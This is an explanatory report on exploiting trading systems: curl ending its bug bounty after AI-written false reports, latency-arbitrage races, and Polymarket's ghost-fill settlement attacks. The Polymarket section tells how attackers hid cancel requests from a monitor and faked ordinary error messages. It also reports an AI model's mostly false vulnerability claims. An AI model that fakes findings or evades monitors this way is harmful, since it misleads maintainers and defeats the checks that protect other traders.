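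DraftKings' prediction market may show what a market with few ordinary users looks like. Davis-Diver reports that the company estimates professional bettors and institutions account for 80 to 90% of the market's volume in states where sports betting is legal. DraftKings aims the product at professionals in those states, so unravelling need not be the cause. Professionals can also trade with one another when they disagree or want to reduce a risk, which the spread example leaves out.

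### Why curl stopped paying for bugs

An institution can also leave by withdrawing an offer. curl is a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. The project used to pay people who reported genuine security flaws, but it ended this bug bounty after AI models made it easy to write convincing reports of flaws that did not exist.

Suppose such a report takes five minutes to produce and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of earning $5,000, so it is worth $5 on average to the sender. If a maintainer needs an hour to disprove each one, the project spends about a thousand hours of work for every reward it pays. The senders do not need to find anything real to have an edge, because the project does nearly all the checking.

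curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, first tried other remedies, which the Linux news site LWN describes. A form asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped, though not enough. The project closed the bounty on February 1, 2026, and curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still rules out any reward.

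The worthless reports then stopped being a problem, but the total number of reports rose. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and that 15 to 16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. Almost all the reports showed signs of AI use. Removing the reward probably discouraged some worthless reports, but it cannot explain why the remaining ones were so good. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg they had seen the same trend, which suggests that better AI tools were responsible.

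Valid reports turned out to be a heavier burden than junk ones, because the project has to fix the problems they identify. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg described working through reports almost all day and worrying about the team's health. By then, AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in under a year. But when Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, the security team agreed with one. Of the other four, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug.

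During one particularly busy week in October, the project received about ten reports a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. At a 15% confirmation rate, it would have a new vulnerability to fix every 16 hours. Stenberg argued in *ignore the slop* (2026) that people who tell the project to ignore "AI slop" misunderstand the problem, because the reports are now "typically accurate and correct". Ignoring them would leave users exposed to attackers with the same tools.

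From October 26, curl therefore began handling all but the most serious vulnerability reports in public, where anyone can help assess them (Stenberg, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, 2026). More than 90% of recent submissions had fallen below the threshold for private handling. The project also limited each contributor to two open code changes at a time. Both rules apply whether or not the sender used AI.

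The project has since sought more AI reports by enrolling in a free scanning service from Anthropic. On November 5, the service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, 44 of them rated low in severity (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). The email included test cases that reproduce the flaws and, for many of them, suggested fixes. These reduce the work of checking reports, which the bounty had left to curl.

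## Speed races and what they cost

When traders compete on speed to exploit a price gap, they can keep less and less of the money they make from it, even if the gap stays as large and as common as ever. Each has to keep paying for faster equipment to go on winning.

### One stale quote

Suppose a dealer offers to sell 1,000 shares at $100.01. A related price jumps in another city, and everyone who is watching can tell that the shares are now worth $100.10. The dealer sends a message to cancel the offer. At the same moment, two trading firms, A and B, each send an order to buy at $100.01. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in the order they arrive:

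- If A's order arrives first, A buys the shares and makes $90 at the dealer's expense. B's order fails, and the dealer's cancellation is too late.
- If B's order arrives first, B makes the $90.
- If the dealer's cancellation arrives first, nobody trades.

This is latency arbitrage. A and B know nothing the dealer doesn't, unlike the informed traders in Glosten and Milgrom's model. They can profit only because the exchange has to process one message before the others.

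If all three are equally fast, the dealer loses two races out of three, at an average cost of $60 per jump. If it races nine firms instead of two, it loses nine times out of ten, and the average cost is $81. The dealer has to recover this from its other customers. If the price jumps like this once for every hundred ordinary trades of 1,000 shares, the dealer has to earn an extra 60 cents on each of those trades with two firms in the race, or 81 cents with nine.

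### Gaps that close sooner without shrinking

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied two products that track the same index of large American companies, a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York. When one price moved, the other lagged for a moment, so a fast trader could buy the cheaper product and sell the more expensive one. The median price gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the median profit stayed at about 0.08 index points, or $4 per futures contract. The number of gaps rose and fell with market volatility and showed no lasting decline. Budish and his coauthors estimated that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year.

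When rivals copy a trading edge, it usually shrinks because their combined orders push the price toward its true value. In a speed race, the first firm to arrive takes the whole quote at the old price, so another rival lowers everyone's chance of winning but doesn't reduce the winner's profit. The next piece of news creates a new opportunity to profit.

How quickly such an edge decays therefore depends on who is using it. The profit per gap in Chicago and New York hardly fell, but a firm that needed 20 milliseconds to react would have caught the typical gap in 2005 and missed it in 2011.

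Keeping up with faster traders was expensive. In 2010, Spread Networks opened a cable between New York and Chicago that had cost about $300 million. It cut a message's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Traders later moved to microwave links, which are faster.

### A race every minute in London

Ordinary market records show who bought a stale quote but not who tried and failed, so for years nobody could count these races. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, used 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including those from failed attempts to trade, covering the 350 largest listed companies over 43 trading days in 2015.

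The researchers counted a race when at least two traders tried to take the same quote, or when one tried to take it while another tried to cancel it. In either case, at least one had to succeed and at least one had to fail. The second message also had to arrive too soon after the first for its sender to have been reacting to it, and always within half a millisecond.

A typical share in one of the 100 largest companies had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, fewer than four pairs a day would have arrived that close together. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the first failed message had reached the exchange before the winning one, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers had reversed their order.

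A share's races took up a total of 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for about 22% of the money traded in the largest companies. The average race was worth only about £2. Winners lost money in about a fifth of races when Aquilina and colleagues valued the shares one second after the race, so even this kind of arbitrage carries some risk.

Six firms won 82% of the races. They took about 80% of the shares traded in races but had posted only 42% of the quotes that were taken. Much of the money therefore came from slower firms that could not cancel their quotes in time. A language model is far too slow to compete in these races itself, but it could write a program that does.

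Aquilina and colleagues express the cost as a tax on all trading outside races. It comes to 0.0053% of the value traded, or 53 pence on a £10,000 trade and £5,300 on a £100 million one. Traders were paying a little over 0.03% to trade at posted prices, so ending the races would cut that cost by about 17% if competition forced dealers to pass on the whole saving.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the prizes in these races came to about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion in stock markets worldwide. The worldwide figure is much less certain, because it applies a relationship found on one exchange in one autumn to the rest of the world. It ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how close together messages must be to count as part of a race. The London figures give some support to the view that ordinary savers need not worry about latency arbitrage, but they are hard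 to reconcile with the 2016 claim by Bill Harts, the head of a lobby group for high-speed traders, that "widespread latency arbitrage is a myth".

### How much of the prize rivals spend

These figures measure what the winners took before paying for their equipment. The economist Gordon Tullock's model of a contest gives a rough idea of how much of a prize its rivals spend trying to win it. Each rival chooses how much to spend, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If a rival spends *x*, the others together spend *y* and the prize is *V*, then

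expected profit = *Vx* / (*x* + *y*) − *x*

Spending one more dollar adds *Vy*/(*x* + *y*)² to the rival's expected winnings, so it stops when that amount has fallen to a dollar. With *n* equal rivals, *y* is (*n* − 1)*x*, which gives

spending per rival = *V*(*n* − 1) / *n*²

total spending = *V*(*n* − 1) / *n*

For a prize of $1 million:

| Rivals | Each spends | Total spent | Each keeps, on average |
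|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $250,000 | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| 3 | $222,000 | $667,000 | $111,000 |
| 6 | $139,000 | $833,000 | $28,000 |
| 10 | $90,000 | $900,000 | $10,000 |

Two rivals would both be better off if they halved their spending, because their chances would stay equal and each would keep $375,000. But either could then earn about $43,000 more by raising its own spending, so the lower spending is hard to maintain.

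If six equal firms had competed for the whole British prize of £60 million, they would have spent £50 million and kept £10 million between them. This is only an illustration, because the model makes several assumptions that real races break:

- The rivals are equally good at turning money into speed. If one of two rivals can buy the same speed at half the price, it keeps 44% of the prize instead of 25%, and the other keeps 11%.
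- Spending more improves a rival's chances gradually. If the fastest firm always won, even two equal rivals would on average spend the whole prize.
- The prize is fixed, and everyone knows how large it is.
- The losers cannot get their money back or use the equipment for anything else. In practice, a fast connection also helps a dealer to cancel its own stale quotes.

Winning the London races depended partly on speed and partly on chance. The three most successful firms together won about 55% of races but also lost about 66% of them (a race can have several losers), so none of them was reliably the fastest.

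### Arbitrage between cryptocurrencies

Crypto markets have speed races too, but in one large study price gaps shrank as the traders got faster. Nemmi, La Morgia and colleagues (2026), in *A Truckload of Satoshis*, looked for one-way arbitrage, in which a trader converts one currency into another through a third because the indirect route gives a better price. Suppose one bitcoin buys either 30 ether or 582,012 dogecoin. If each dogecoin sells for 0.0000516 ether, the indirect route yields 30.03 ether, a gain of about 0.1%.

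Exchanges do not publish traders' identities, so Nemmi and colleagues looked for pairs of trades in which the second came a fraction of a second after the first and used almost exactly the amount the first had produced. They found 402 million likely cases on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, between August 2017 and May 2023. The trades made $73.3 million before fees. At the lowest fees Binance published, the traders would have kept $31.2 million, less than the exchange would have collected.

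In one common version of the trade, most activity at first had a delay of 70 to 80 milliseconds between the two steps. By the last few months of the data, the delay was under 10 milliseconds for nearly all of it. The average price gap also narrowed over those years. It was 0.06% over the whole period but only 0.038% in the spring of 2023, when the lowest published fees for the two steps totaled 0.036% to 0.048%. An agent paying the higher fees charged to ordinary customers would have lost money on the average gap.

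Binance seems to have had both kinds of competition. A gap between the futures and the fund opens at its full size when news arrives, but a gap between cryptocurrencies may open gradually as a large order moves one of the prices, so a faster bot can trade before it has grown. That would explain why the gaps shrank as the delays did, but Nemmi and colleagues did not test this explanation, and a calmer or busier market could also have shrunk the gaps. On Kraken, a smaller exchange, trading also became faster, but the gaps showed no clear trend.

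Nemmi and colleagues could not see failed attempts, and they chose their time limits partly based on where the trades were profitable, so they probably overstate what a typical bot earned. But bots kept making the higher-fee version of the trade for almost a year in which it appeared to lose money. Some had probably negotiated lower fees, which would have given them an edge over a newcomer with identical software.

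### Who ends up with the money

Stock exchanges sell the speed that trading firms need for these races. They charge for faster data feeds and for co-location, which lets a firm keep its computers in the same building as the exchange's. Budish, Lee and Shim (2019) model the American market in an early version of *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*. In their model, exchanges compete so hard on trading fees that they make no profit from them, but they earn lasting profits from selling speed. An exchange that ended the race would lose that income, so exchanges can keep a wasteful design even when a better one is available, as Budish, Lee and Shim (2024) conclude in the published version.

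On Ethereum, the blockchain whose currency is ether, traders have a more direct way to pay to go first. The network adds a block of transactions about every 12 seconds. Firms called builders assemble competing versions of the next block, decide the order of transactions in their own version, and bid to have it chosen. A proposer makes the choice. The network selects the proposer from people and firms that have locked up at least 32 ether as a deposit.

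*Becoming Immutable* (Canidio and Pahari, 2025) examines 15,097 blocks proposed during eight minutes on December 3, 2024, nearly all of which were not selected. Two bots that appeared to belong to the rival builders Titan and Rsync dominated the bidding. They traded with liquidity pools whose prices were slower to update than those on ordinary exchanges. Their payments made up about 60% of the fees in the blocks that included their trades.

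In one auction that Canidio and Pahari followed closely, both builders raised their bids near the end until they were keeping almost none of their blocks' revenue. Titan's bot seems to have had the more valuable opportunity, because its bids implied that it could get a 1.9% better price elsewhere for a small token called MOG. Rsync still won by giving up more of its revenue. Nearly all the profit from both the arbitrage and the speed went to the proposer, who didn't need a bot to find the price gap.

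They picked this auction partly because the competition was so intense, so proposers probably get less in a typical auction. Three builders produce more than 90% of Ethereum's blocks, and a builder can win with a lower bid when its rivals can't offer much.

Only the winner pays in such an auction, so two equal rivals can bid away the entire prize, whereas in Tullock's model they spend half of it. The traders end up with less, but the spending is less wasteful because a payment to a proposer only moves money between parties, while a faster cable uses up labour and materials. Bots on the Base blockchain wasted resources differently, by filling blocks with failed attempts.

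The bots also affected other users. Canidio and Pahari found 34 ordinary users' trades that would have succeeded in some of the proposed blocks and failed in others. When such a trade was in the same direction as a bot's, it was about 18 percentage points less likely to succeed in a block that included the bot, probably because the bot had already taken the good price. Trades in the opposite direction did slightly better. Most users would have noticed nothing, since about 95% of their trades had the same outcome in every proposed block.

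### Batch auctions

Budish, Cramton and Shim propose that exchanges collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price, instead of handling orders one at a time.

In the earlier example, suppose firm A is 10 millionths of a second faster than the dealer. On an ordinary exchange, A always gets to the stale quote first. With an auction every tenth of a second, A's lead matters only about once in 10,000 times, when the news arrives so near the end of a batch that A's order makes the cutoff and the dealer's cancellation misses it.

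Even then, A gains little if B also makes the cutoff. Both want the dealer's 1,000 shares, so they bid against each other until the price reaches about $100.10. The dealer sells at the new value and loses nothing. A faster connection is then worth very little, so firms have much less reason to buy one.

The drawback of the auction is a short wait, a twentieth of a second on average. Few investors would notice it, but a dealer that sells shares in the auction may want to buy a related product elsewhere immediately, and the price of that product could move while the dealer waits. An exchange that switches to auctions alone also has to attract traders from rivals that still offer continuous trading, and it gives up its income from selling speed. A regulator could solve the problem of switching alone by requiring every exchange to switch, but it would be imposing a design that few large markets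 have tried.

### Speed bumps

A speed bump is a short delay that an exchange adds to incoming messages. Delaying every message equally does not help the dealer, because A's order still arrives before the cancellation. To protect posted quotes, the exchange has to let some messages or price updates skip the delay.

IEX, an American exchange, delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second. During the delay, its computers can update the prices of certain hidden orders, so fast traders cannot trade with them at a stale price. Some hidden orders get further protection when IEX's software predicts that the price is about to move against them. Peng, Guo and Meng compared IEX with nine other American exchanges in early 2017. They found that its adverse selection, the losses from trading with better-informed traders, was among the lowest for shares of small and medium-sized companies. The protection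 probably helped, but traders choose where to send their orders, so IEX may also have attracted a smaller share of better-informed traders.

TSX Alpha, a Canadian exchange, went further in September 2015. It added a random delay of one to three milliseconds to orders that would trade immediately, while dealers could use a type of order that let them cancel without delay. This protects a dealer from latency arbitrage, but it can hurt an ordinary investor with a large order. Suppose a pension fund wants 3,000 shares and sends an order for 1,000 to each of three exchanges, including Alpha. The orders on the other two exchanges trade at once. A dealer on Alpha sees those trades, guesses that a third order is coming and cancels its offer before the delay ends. The fund then has to pay more for its last 1,000 shares.

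Chen, Foley and colleagues (2016) found in *The Value of a Millisecond* that fast dealers on Alpha made more money after the change, but that trading became more expensive across the Canadian market for people who accept posted prices. In the 2017 version, they report that the fast dealers also gained at the expense of other dealers, and that the harm was greatest in shares where dealers had already been losing the most to sudden price moves. If Alpha's dealers can avoid the orders most likely to lose them money, dealers on other exchanges may receive more of those orders and have to widen their spreads.

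The Bank of Canada's *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (2018) examined the same change and found no evidence that it affected market-wide trading costs. Alpha introduced new fees along with the delay, so it is difficult to isolate the delay's effect in either study. *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) calls the evidence mixed and notes that researchers can rarely see how much firms spend on speed. Neither Canadian result therefore shows whether the delay reduced the spending that speed bumps are supposed to discourage.

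Alpha's owner, TMX Group, rejected the criticism. After a Canadian regulator published its own, more favourable study, TMX executive Kevin Sampson told Markets Media that the study "puts to bed a lot of misconceptions". Another defence, quoted in Wealth Professional's *TSX Alpha is under scrutiny from Australian academics*, was that traders who see no value in the model don't have to use Alpha. This is a reasonable reply to the pension fund, which could send its orders elsewhere, but not to dealers on other exchanges, who are affected even if they don't use Alpha.

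Trading firms that take posted prices object that a one-sided delay lets dealers advertise prices they may not honour. Currency traders make much the same complaint about last look. In February 2020, the American securities regulator rejected a plan by the exchange EDGA to impose a delay of up to four milliseconds on orders that take posted prices, ruling that EDGA had not shown that the delay would avoid unfair discrimination between traders.

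## Attack and patch on Polymarket's settlement system

On Polymarket, some traders could cancel a trade after the exchange had told both sides it was done. They let winning trades go through and cancelled losing ones. Polymarket banned accounts, replaced its trading software and changed its customers' wallets, and the attackers kept changing their methods. *The Ghosts of Polymarket* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the attacks and Polymarket's responses from public blockchain records.

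### A free option to cancel

Polymarket matches buyers and sellers on its own computers because a blockchain is too slow for fast trading. It reports the match to both sides immediately, then submits the trade to the Polygon blockchain, which adds a block of transactions about every two seconds. A smart contract there swaps the buyer's money for the seller's contracts.

Until May 2026, traders generally kept full control of their wallets while they waited for a trade to settle. The smart contract checked that both orders were still valid, the money was still there, the exchange still had permission to move it, and the receiving wallet accepted the delivery. If a trader made any check fail, for example by emptying their wallet, the trade did not happen. Traders call this a ghost fill, because the exchange has reported a trade that never takes place.

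Suppose a contract costs *c* dollars and pays $1 with probability *p*. Ignoring fees,

ordinary buyer's expected profit = *p* − *c*

expected profit of a buyer who can cancel losing trades = *p*(1 − *c*)

If a contract costs 50 cents and has a 50% chance of paying out, an ordinary buyer breaks even on average, while a buyer who can cancel makes an average of 25 cents at the seller's expense. Even at a price of 90 cents, the buyer who can cancel would make an average of five cents on the same contract. If only half of the attempts to cancel succeed, the average profit at 50 cents is 12.5 cents. Cancelling cost only about two cents, according to *Ghost-Filled Orders* (Chen, Long and Su, 2026), a separate study of the same attacks.

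The option is most valuable when important news arrives between the match and the settlement. It is well suited to Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin markets, where a contract worth 50 cents at the match can be worthless seconds later. Polymarket launched these markets in February 2026, according to *Polymarket's Five-Minute Markets Open to Manipulation, Paper Finds* (Castro, 2026). Shen and colleagues found that failed settlements, typically a few hundred a day in late 2025, rose more than a hundredfold during early 2026. More than a million of the 2026 failures were in five-minute markets.

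In the clearest case, one account traded in 360 of these markets and cancelled 120 times. Of the 287 positions it let settle, 286 won. All its matches came after the result was known, so it could keep winning trades and cancel losing ones.

### How many failures were deliberate

Trades can also fail by accident. To separate accidents from attacks, Shen and colleagues collected every failed settlement from August 15, 2025 to August 15, 2026, replayed each one to find which check had failed, and searched for an action by one of the traders that had caused the failure. They counted a withdrawal as an attack only if the trader made it after signing the order and no other trade had used up the money, but they always counted deliveries that a wallet rejected.

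Of the 2,037,304 settlement failures found, 994,196 (48.8%) were attributed to attacks. In the worst hour, on May 4, 24.3% of all settlements failed, whether by attack or by accident.

Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 1,527 attributed failures by hand. They disagreed on six, which a third researcher resolved, and the team found no misclassified cases. Few of the attributed failures, then, probably fall outside the study's definition of an attack. But that definition ignores traders' intent, so it would include someone who withdrew money and forgot about an open order.

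The count could also be too low. Insufficient balances caused 1,069,773 failures, and the researchers attributed only 143,062 of those to deliberate withdrawals. Chen and colleagues traced most of the failures in which the buyer's money was missing and found that 72% came within one block of the transaction that reduced the balance. Some of these traders may have been cancelling their trades, while others may have spent the same money on another trade.

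The pattern of losses is better evidence of intent. Chen and colleagues examined 757,580 failures in which the trader acted to cancel less than a minute before a market ended, or later. Had the trades settled, the traders who cancelled would have lost $61.3 million on some and gained only $0.38 million on others. Accidents could produce part of this imbalance, because people who know the result rush to accept outdated offers, whose owners would lose on most of those trades. But the imbalance was just as strong among takers, who choose when to trade. After a market had ended, 98% of takers' failed trades would have lost them money.

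Shen and colleagues estimated the losses avoided in all the attacks they had identified, counting each order once even if it failed several times. The orders were worth $141.3 million and would have lost $103.7 million, or 73 cents per dollar. Bets that traders chose without knowing the result would lose far less on average.

The $103.7 million is not the attackers' profit. Many attackers would never have placed these orders without a way to cancel them. They profited from the trades they let through and from other accounts that gained when trades failed, but Shen and colleagues could not trace enough of either to estimate a total.

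Polymarket rewards traders for posting offers, and some of these payments can be traced. An attacker could post an offer, collect the reward and cancel whenever someone accepted. Polymarket paid $13,397.65 in these rewards to 1,567 attacking accounts, one of which received a third of the money without completing a trade.

### Moves and countermoves

The attackers had four ways to make a settlement fail:

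| Method | Attacks before the April 28 upgrade | Attacks after it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling all of one's orders at once | 25,790 | 0 |
| Withdrawing the money | 127,844 | 15,218 |
| Withdrawing permission to move the money | 20,792 | 8,924 |
| Refusing delivery of the contracts | 47,524 | 748,104 |

The first method used a public feature of the exchange's smart contract. Attackers used it openly, so Polymarket began watching for it and banning the accounts. The attackers then hid the same request inside other transactions, where a monitor that read only the outer layer would miss it. Meanwhile, traders were complaining publicly. Van Haaster reports in *Polymarket Traders Allege Settlement Exploit Targeting Liquidity Providers* that the odds in one market jumped from about 0.6% to nearly 30%, and that Polymarket posted a warning about a "technical exploit" without explaining it.

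On April 28, 2026, Polymarket replaced its trading software and removed the feature, which ended that method of attack. But that method had accounted for only 12% of attacks before the upgrade. In the week after it, 862,423 settlements failed, compared with 1,090,017 in the previous eight and a half months. Most of these new failures came from wallets that rejected delivery.

The surge in refusals is too large to be explained by attackers switching from the first method, because the increase was about 27 times the total number of attacks that had used that method. The upgrade may have coincided with the spread of a better method. Attackers who refused delivery did not have to act before the trade settled. Once the owner had set up a wallet this way, every purchase it made would fail. One such wallet caused 589 failures in about twelve seconds.

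A wallet that refuses every delivery also gives up its winning purchases, so it doesn't by itself give its owner a free option. Some wallets had a switch that let their owners choose when to accept deliveries. Other attackers may have wanted to disrupt the market instead, since a failed trade could remove competitors' offers.

Shen and colleagues found 30 versions of this method, out of 37 across all four methods. Some produced error messages like those from ordinary problems, such as an insufficient balance, so that Polymarket's staff would be less likely to recognise an attack. The attacks cost Polymarket about $162,000 in blockchain fees over the year, or 16 cents each.

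On May 4, Polymarket began moving customers to deposit wallets. Withdrawals and permission changes from these wallets have to go through Polymarket, which can block them while a trade is waiting to settle. The share of failed settlements fell from about 8% to 0.3% within two days and averaged 0.04% from then until mid-August. Polymarket was also banning attackers at the time, so the bans could explain some of the drop. But it had been banning accounts for months while failures rose, which suggests that the wallets caused most of the drop.

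Chen and colleagues point out that deposit wallets weaken one of the attractions of a blockchain exchange, customers' control over their own money. Traders gave up some of that control so that others could rely on their trades.

Older accounts remained a problem. Attackers had created thirteen wallets on May 3 and 4, just before the change, and left them idle. On May 9 these wallets caused 4,498 failures. The next day, Polymarket announced that it had banned several clusters of accounts that predated the new wallets, according to BlockBeats' *Polymarket* (2026). By June it was also automatically banning accounts that changed how their wallets handled deliveries.

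Deposit wallets are now the default, but Polymarket still supports older wallet types and lets some approved customers trade directly from their own accounts. Chen and colleagues warn that users with older accounts may still be able to cancel trades. At the year's average volume, a failure rate of 0.04% is about 700 trades a day, though many of those failures could have innocent causes.

Some of Polymarket's moves removed a method, while others only made its users easier to catch:

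| Polymarket's move | Did it remove a method? | What attackers could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Bans for cancelling all orders at once | No | Hide the request or open a new account |
| April upgrade | Yes, one of four | Use the other three |
| Deposit wallets | Largely, for accounts that have them | Use older accounts |
| Bans for causing ghost fills | No | Attack from another account |

Removing an attack method stops everyone who relies on it, including attackers nobody has identified, but it leaves other weaknesses in place. Similarly, Go programs trained to resist earlier attacks have lost to new ones. The deposit wallets were more effective than the April upgrade because they removed the control over wallets that several attack methods relied on.

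### Why banning accounts was not enough

Shen and colleagues linked the attacks to 47,441 accounts. Of these, 65% caused one failure and then went quiet, so banning those accounts afterwards achieved nothing. New accounts were also easy to make. One source funded 24,539 new wallets in five days.

However, the 31,000 or so single-use accounts carried out only about 3% of the attacks. The other 16,000 or so accounts averaged nearly 60 attacks each. If Polymarket had banned every account immediately after its first attack, and the attackers had not replaced any of them, it would have prevented 95% of the attacks.

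Attackers would have replaced many of the banned accounts. With an instant ban, an attacker loses one account per attack, so the ban works only if a new account costs more than the attack is expected to earn. When accounts cost almost nothing, even a perfect detector does little to deter attacks. According to Coinlive, Polymarket said that deposit wallets would stop people from creating accounts in bulk. If so, they also make bans more effective by making replacement accounts more expensive.

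Banning everyone whose trades fail would also punish honest traders. A mistake in the upgraded software's fee check caused 21,076 failures, many of them on ordinary sales that Polymarket's website generated. One trading bot had 1,103 failures because Polymarket matched several of its orders at once without checking that it could pay for them all.

### Baiting arbitrage bots

Some attackers used ghost fills to trap arbitrage bots. The largest arbitrage accounts on Polymarket appear to be automated, according to DL News' *Polymarket users lost millions of dollars to 'bot-like' bettors*. Their behaviour is easy to predict because an arbitrage bot will try to buy a full set of contracts whenever the set costs less than $1.

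Suppose an event has three possible winners, A, B and C, and "yes" contracts on them cost 40, 30 and 25 cents. A bot buys all three for 95 cents and expects to collect $1. But the offer on C came from an attacker, who cancels after the match. The bot now holds only A and B, which cost it 70 cents and will pay nothing if C wins. If it sells them quickly to reduce that risk, the attacker can bid low for them. If the attacker gets the pair for 40 cents, the bot loses 30 cents.

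Shen and colleagues describe one case in which they could trace the money, in a market on a women's speed-skating relay at the 2026 Winter Olympics. Someone used ten accounts to post false arbitrage opportunities, then cancelled the trades after a bot had accepted them. The bot sold the contracts it was left with to another account, which had placed a low bid in advance and later collected $4,415.37 from them. The profit was smaller because the account had paid for the contracts, but the researchers do not give the price.

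The bot's calculation was correct for the offers it could see, but it wrongly treated a reported match as a completed trade. Shen and colleagues recommend that bots wait for settlement before acting on a match, and since July Polymarket has told some developers to keep checking each trade until it either has a blockchain record or has failed. But the apparent arbitrage opportunities that Cheng and colleagues saw during basketball games lasted a median of 3.6 seconds, so a bot that waits two seconds for each purchase to settle will often miss the rest of the set.

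Chen and colleagues suspect that attackers also profited by removing their competitors' offers. A burst of failed trades can leave only a few poorly priced offers, and an attacker who had already placed an offer could then trade at an unusually good price. In one Bitcoin market, a single account repeatedly bought at the low prices that appeared during such bursts. The researchers found 64,604 bursts, and in 77% of them one account was responsible for at least 90% of the failures.

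Their evidence that bursts moved prices is weaker. In 64% of the bursts with enough trading to judge, the average price during the burst was higher or lower than both the price before and the price after. But if a price only fluctuates randomly around a steady level, the second of three readings will be the highest or lowest two-thirds of the time. The researchers also found no clear link between the accounts that caused the failures and those that profited.

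Nobody knows how many of the attackers or their victims used AI models. Blockchain records do not show whether a person, a simple script or a language model chose a trade. All the attacks in the two studies could have come from ordinary programs that people wrote and revised.

### The same gap in other markets

Since 2018, markets for digital art tokens have matched trades before settling them. Attackers can cancel trades there too, but they gain little because the price of an artwork rarely changes in a few seconds. If small price changes follow a normal distribution, the right to cancel is worth about 0.4 times their standard deviation. That right is worth about four cents on a $1,000 artwork whose price typically moves by ten cents before settlement, but $500 on $1,000 of 50-cent Bitcoin contracts that are about to pay out or expire.

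This explanation fits the evidence, but Shen and colleagues checked only one large art market, where they found no ghost fills. They also found 167 other smart contracts that reuse Polymarket's exchange design and together hold at least $23 million. Four of these had ghost fills. They argue that such copies have been attacked less than Polymarket because they have less trading and smaller rewards. However, on one copy's worst day, 17.1% of settlements failed, twice Polymarket's daily peak of 8.5%. The researchers did not determine how many of those failures were deliberate, since their full analysis covers only Polymarket.

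Chen and colleagues tested three other prediction markets with small orders of their own and canceled trades after they were matched on all three. They judged that only one gave attackers a way to profit. That market had added a delay before settlement to protect ordinary users from faster bots. Ordinary users could not cancel during the delay, but anyone who knew how to act directly on the blockchain could, and the delay gave them more time to see where the price was going.

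## How learning agents exploit each other

Polymarket had to change its software or its rules each time attackers found another way to cancel trades. When two learning agents play or bargain repeatedly, the losing agent can change how it plays, so an agent that exploits a rival's mistake has to consider what happens once the rival notices.

### The risk in exploiting a mistake

Suppose the loser of each round of rock-paper-scissors pays the winner $1. An opponent plays rock half the time, paper a quarter of the time and scissors a quarter of the time. An agent that always plays paper wins half the rounds, draws a quarter and loses a quarter, so it makes 25 cents a round on average. If the opponent notices and switches to scissors, the agent loses $1 a round. An agent that plays each move a third of the time at random breaks even on average against any opponent, including this one.

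Exploitability is the most that a best-responding opponent could win from a fixed strategy. (If the game favours one side, only winnings beyond what perfect play would bring are counted.) Balanced play has an exploitability of zero, and always playing paper has an exploitability of $1. An agent can also play paper with probability *w* and balanced play the rest of the time, which gives

profit from the biased opponent = 0.25*w*

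exploitability = *w*

A lower *w* reduces the profit and the risk in the same proportion, so at any *w* the agent needs four rounds of profit to offset the loss from each round it plays after the opponent has caught on.

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) presents a better way to limit the risk. The agent assumes that the opponent will stick to its habit with probability *p* and will otherwise play whatever hurts the agent most. The best strategy under that assumption is called a restricted Nash response. In this game, if *p* is between 2/3 and 8/9, the agent should play paper two-thirds of the time and rock one-third. If *p* is lower, it should play the balanced strategy, and if *p* is higher, it should always play paper.

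| Strategy | Profit per round from the biased opponent | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0 | 0 |
| Paper with *w* = 1/3, otherwise balanced | 8.3 cents | 33 cents |
| Two-thirds paper, one-third rock | 16.7 cents | 33 cents |
| Always paper | 25 cents | $1 |

The restricted Nash response earns twice as much as the simple mixture for the same risk because it plays rock more often, which beats the scissors an alert opponent would switch to. Johanson and his coauthors tested the method in two-player Texas hold'em poker. Their strategies exploited the opponent's habits but were much more robust than strategies designed only to exploit them.

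An exploiter can be easier to spot than the mistake it exploits. By the formula used earlier for bettors, the agent needs about 36 rounds to be fairly sure that its opponent plays rock half the time rather than a third. The opponent might need only three or four rounds to notice that the agent always plays paper, because a balanced player picks paper three times in a row only once in 27 tries. If the agent played paper two-thirds of the time, the opponent would need about eight rounds to notice.

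Ganzfried and Sandholm showed in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015) that an agent can exploit an opponent's mistakes while guaranteeing that it will not lose on average, provided the opponent makes gifts. Gifts are moves that lose money even against balanced play, such as folding an unbeatable poker hand. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, since balanced play breaks even against all three moves.

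But suppose a player can also forfeit a round and pay $1. An opponent that forfeits twice has given the agent $2, so the agent can risk playing paper for two rounds. If it loses both, it is back where it started. The agent cannot risk its lucky wins in the same way, because balanced play also produces equally large unlucky losses. An agent that gambled away its lucky wins would end up behind on average.

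Ganzfried and Sandholm tested safe strategies in Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker. Against strong opponents that changed their play, these strategies did significantly better than always playing the best response to the opponent's past behaviour.

### What a patient opponent can take from a learner

Many learning algorithms offer a different kind of protection. Their designers measure them by regret:

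regret = total from the best single action in hindsight − total the agent earned

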